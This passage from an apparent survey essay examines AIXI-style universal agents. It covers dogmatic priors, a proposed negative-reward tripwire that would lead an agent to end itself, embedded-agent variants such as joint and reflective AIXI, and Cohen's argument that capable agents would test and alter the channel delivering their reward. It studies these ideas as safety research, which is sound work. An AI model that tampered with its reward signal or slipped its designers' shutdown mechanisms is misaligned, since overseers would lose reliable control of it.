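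These results pass the test better than the other two arguments. The theorems about an agent that knows its environment do not involve a prior. Survival is evidence for the safe twin under any prior that gives both environments some weight. Martin and colleagues state the limit theorem only for the weights $2^{-K}$, but the bound in their proof works for any prior that gives the safe twin a positive weight $w$, with $\ln(1/w)$ in place of $K \ln 2$, so even an AIXI with a dogmatic prior will become confident that it is going to survive.

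The agent's actions still depend on the prior, and changing the range of rewards can reverse the effect of the dogmatic prior. With rewards between 0 and 1, death is as bad as hell, so a prior that assigns high probability to death after any departure from $\pi$ keeps the agent on $\pi$. With rewards between −1 and 0, death is the best possible outcome, so the same prior gives the agent a reason to depart. To keep the agent on $\pi$, the prior would have to assign high probability to a reward of −1 forever after any departure.

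Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire. An agent that prefers death would destroy itself once it could, instead of improving itself into a superintelligence, and its designers wouldn't have to specify and enforce a shutdown condition. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to end its life is a hard design problem.

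The tripwire also depends on what the agent believes. Suppose the agent gets −0.2 at every step, $\gamma = 0.9$, and a failed attempt to end its life gives a reward of −1 for one step. One attempt has value $-0.28(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability that it succeeds, and never trying has value $-0.2$, so the agent tries only if $q$ is above 29%. A prior that gives success a lower probability disables the tripwire, and a failed attempt makes the agent less likely to try that method again.

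### Agents that are part of their world

In this model of death, the percepts stop, but the agent's program is unaffected because it is not part of the environment. Some critics consider this separation a deeper fault than any problem with the prior. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) grants that AIXI does reasonably well in all computable environments under some assumptions. Those assumptions have to include a favourable prior, but the objection to the separation would apply even with a perfect one.

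Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to someone playing a video game who does not suspect that the game also runs the player. If an engineer is going to replace part of a robot's program tonight, AIXI can learn to expect that its commands will have no effect tomorrow, or that its percepts will stop. It cannot expect the new program to change how it chooses, because it plans on the assumption that it will maximise the same value for the rest of its life. It also cannot consider itself or another AIXI as part of the environment, because its hypotheses include only computable environments and AIXI is not computable.

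This criticism is more serious for the tripwire argument than for the other two. The camera and the card are ordinary parts of a computable environment, so AIXI can discover that its reward comes through a camera without knowing that it is itself a physical object. The tripwire is meant to stop an agent from improving itself, but AIXI has no hypothesis in which its own program changes.

The most direct repair would be to predict the agent's actions along with everything else it observes, using one universal mixture. Wyeth and Hutter call the result *joint AIXI* and point out that researchers have usually assumed, without proof, that it fails.

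Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about the world. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses. In one, agents like it take $\alpha$ nine times out of ten and there is a prize in the next room. In the other, they take $\alpha$ one time out of ten and the room is empty. When joint AIXI evaluates $\alpha$, it raises the weight of the first hypothesis to 90%, although taking $\alpha$ does not put a prize in the room. Choosing an action for what it indicates about the world, as well as what it causes, is known as *evidential decision theory*. AIXI reasons causally, because its choice of action does not change the weights.

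Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI's predictions in a very simple environment, where the reward always equals the action, 0 or 1. For some sequences of actions, the joint mixture never learns this rule reliably, because the probability it gives to the correct reward is infinitely often below some fixed number less than 1. If that number is 0.9, the probability of the whole correct sequence is below 0.003% after 100 such steps, and it goes to zero. Under AIXI's ordinary mixture, this probability never falls below the prior weight of the true environment.

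Rescaling the mixture at every step, so that the probabilities of the next symbol add up to 1, removes the failure. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the rescaled mixture eventually predicts every deterministic environment correctly, whatever the agent does. In the failing case, the missing probability must therefore be the probability that no symbol arrives. If this is read as the chance of death, as Martin and colleagues propose, joint AIXI learns that the reward equals the action but infinitely often expects a sizeable chance of dying.

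This is weaker evidence against joint AIXI than it may seem, because in the proof an adversary picks the actions. Joint AIXI picks its own and may never produce a harmful sequence, so nobody knows whether it behaves well in reasonable environments. Wyeth and Hutter had to consider the worst case because joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of them describes joint AIXI's behaviour correctly. Whether rescaling also works in random environments is an open problem.

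Another repair gives the agent and its hypotheses access to a reflective oracle, which AIQI also uses. This *reflective AIXI* is as hard to compute as the environments it considers, so its hypotheses can include itself and other agents like it. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so a program that uses random numbers can approximate the agent more and more closely as it runs. Wyeth and Hutter call this approach excellent but see a serious limitation, since the agent still has unlimited computing power and it is unclear how such a model would treat an agent that improves itself step by step.

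Meulemans and colleagues use the same kind of oracle for their agents, which predict their own actions. They argue that this changes how similar agents treat each other. Suppose that two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. Under standard game theory, each should defect. But an agent that treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will do cooperates if it thinks the probability that they will choose the same action is above 5/7, or about 71%.

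They prove that a universal prior always expects some similarity between the agent and its environment. A universe with two copies of a program has a shorter description than one with two different programs. But some similarity may not be enough for cooperation. Suppose each program takes 1,000 bits and an instruction to copy it takes 10. A universe with two copies then takes 1,010 bits, while a universe with a specific, different second program takes 2,000. However, there may be nearly $2^{1000}$ different programs that could be the second one, and together their universes can outweigh the one with copies by up to about 1,000 to 1. The outcome depends on the length of the copying instruction, which depends on the reference machine.

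Modelling the agent as part of its world does not solve the problem of bad priors either. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach a *subjective* equilibrium, in which each agent acts optimally given its own beliefs. An agent that believes any departure from $\pi$ leads to hell meets this condition as long as it follows $\pi$. A better theory of embedded agents therefore still needs a reason to prefer one prior over another. Deciding whether the separation of agent and world is the main fault would require theorems about joint AIXI when it chooses its own actions, and a theory of agents with limited computing power.

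### Using the ideal with its assumptions stated

The best argument for continuing to use AIXI is that we have to think about some systems before anyone has built them. Martin and colleagues give this reason for studying universal agents, and add that it would be naive to expect every agent to behave the same way. *From AGI to ASI* compares the theory to thermodynamics, which is not a direct guide to building a modern engine. The comparison is somewhat generous to AIXI, because the laws of thermodynamics do not depend on a choice of units in the way that AIXI's behaviour depends on a choice of machine.

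The safety arguments become conditional statements once their assumptions are included. For example, an agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ that earns 0.8 from its job will test the camera if it gives the channel hypothesis more than 4% of the weight and testing means losing one step of reward. An agent that treats death as worth 0 and expects only negative rewards will end its life if it can. These statements are true on every reference machine. They are useful for a real system if someone can find out its weights and rewards.

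Meulemans and colleagues call their agents "an appealing theoretical model organism" for AI systems built on large neural networks that predict both actions and percepts. One reason for such a comparison, given in *From AGI to ASI*, is that training a network to predict huge amounts of text can be viewed as approximating a universal predictor with limited resources. AIXI's recipe would then add explicit planning. The paper leaves open how closely today's agents follow this recipe.

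### Do worst-case priors matter for trained networks?

One can accept all the theorems and still think they are nearly irrelevant to trained systems. Nobody picks a network's prior to make it fail. Its inclinations come from its architecture and its training data, which include the experiences of many people who took many different actions. There is no obvious reason why training would produce a dogmatic prior that puts most of its weight on a punishment that never occurs in the data.

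This objection weakens any direct inference from dogmatic priors to trained networks, but it does not weaken the argument about reward and may even strengthen it. The dogmatic prior made testing the camera look not worthwhile, so that reason for doubt goes away if trained networks are not dogmatic. Cohen also expects developers to build advanced agents on pretrained models of the world. A model that already knows about cameras, computers and buttons can describe the channel hypothesis in few extra bits, and with $\gamma = 0.999$ testing is still worthwhile with up to seven.

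Milder problems with priors can also arise without an adversary. AIXI can stop exploring too early whichever universal machine defines its prior, and a trained agent that rarely takes an action collects little evidence about it. However, Cohen notes that an agent that has stopped learning, such as a network whose weights are fixed after training, cannot experiment to distinguish the intended hypothesis from the channel hypothesis, though he expects few developers to give up continual learning without a good reason.

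A more serious objection is that trained agents may not be trying to get reward at all. Training reinforces whatever behaviour earned reward, and a chess program can play very well because it aims to win at chess rather than to get reward. Critics add that people learn partly from rewards in the brain, yet most do not devote their lives to triggering those rewards directly.

Cohen agrees about chess but not about tasks where the agent has to discover quickly what earns reward. For example, an agent that is repeatedly given unfamiliar video games and can play each one 50 times has to form and test ideas about where the reward comes from to do well. The critics answered that people manage this with prior ideas about what counts as success, which they update for each game. Cohen replied that when reward is the measure of success, this amounts to trying to get reward. He argues that an agent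 that finds this strategy useful in new games would also try it elsewhere. He also points out that many human goals, such as sexual attraction, are innate, so people's indifference to direct stimulation is weak evidence about agents whose goals come entirely from rewards.

Cohen's example shows that some tasks require an agent to reason about the source of its reward. It does not show that the agent will reason this way when doing a familiar job, since a system can have an ability that it uses only in certain situations. One could investigate this by training an agent on many unfamiliar games, then giving it a routine task with an easy and harmless way to alter its own reward signal. The experiment would test whether the agent alters the signal, and whether it does so more often as the training games become more varied.

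To apply the conditional statements, one also has to find out what a trained agent believes. An earlier theorem shows when this is possible. If an agent is nearly optimal at a wide enough range of goals, one can approximately reconstruct its environment by querying the agent, without looking inside it. The theorem required an agent that never randomises and an environment that it can observe completely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both requirements, which brings the result closer to the setting of AIXI.

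For example, one can offer an agent a choice between two goals. The first is met if a door opens at most $k$ times in 100 pushes, and the second is met if it opens more than $k$ times. If the agent switches from the second goal to the first when $k$ passes 30, it is acting as if the door opens about 30% of the time.

But this works only where the agent is competent. An agent with a dogmatic belief that opening a certain door leads to hell will fail at goals that lie behind the door. It therefore does not meet the theorem's condition there, and the theorem does not guarantee that anyone can learn from its choices what is behind the door.
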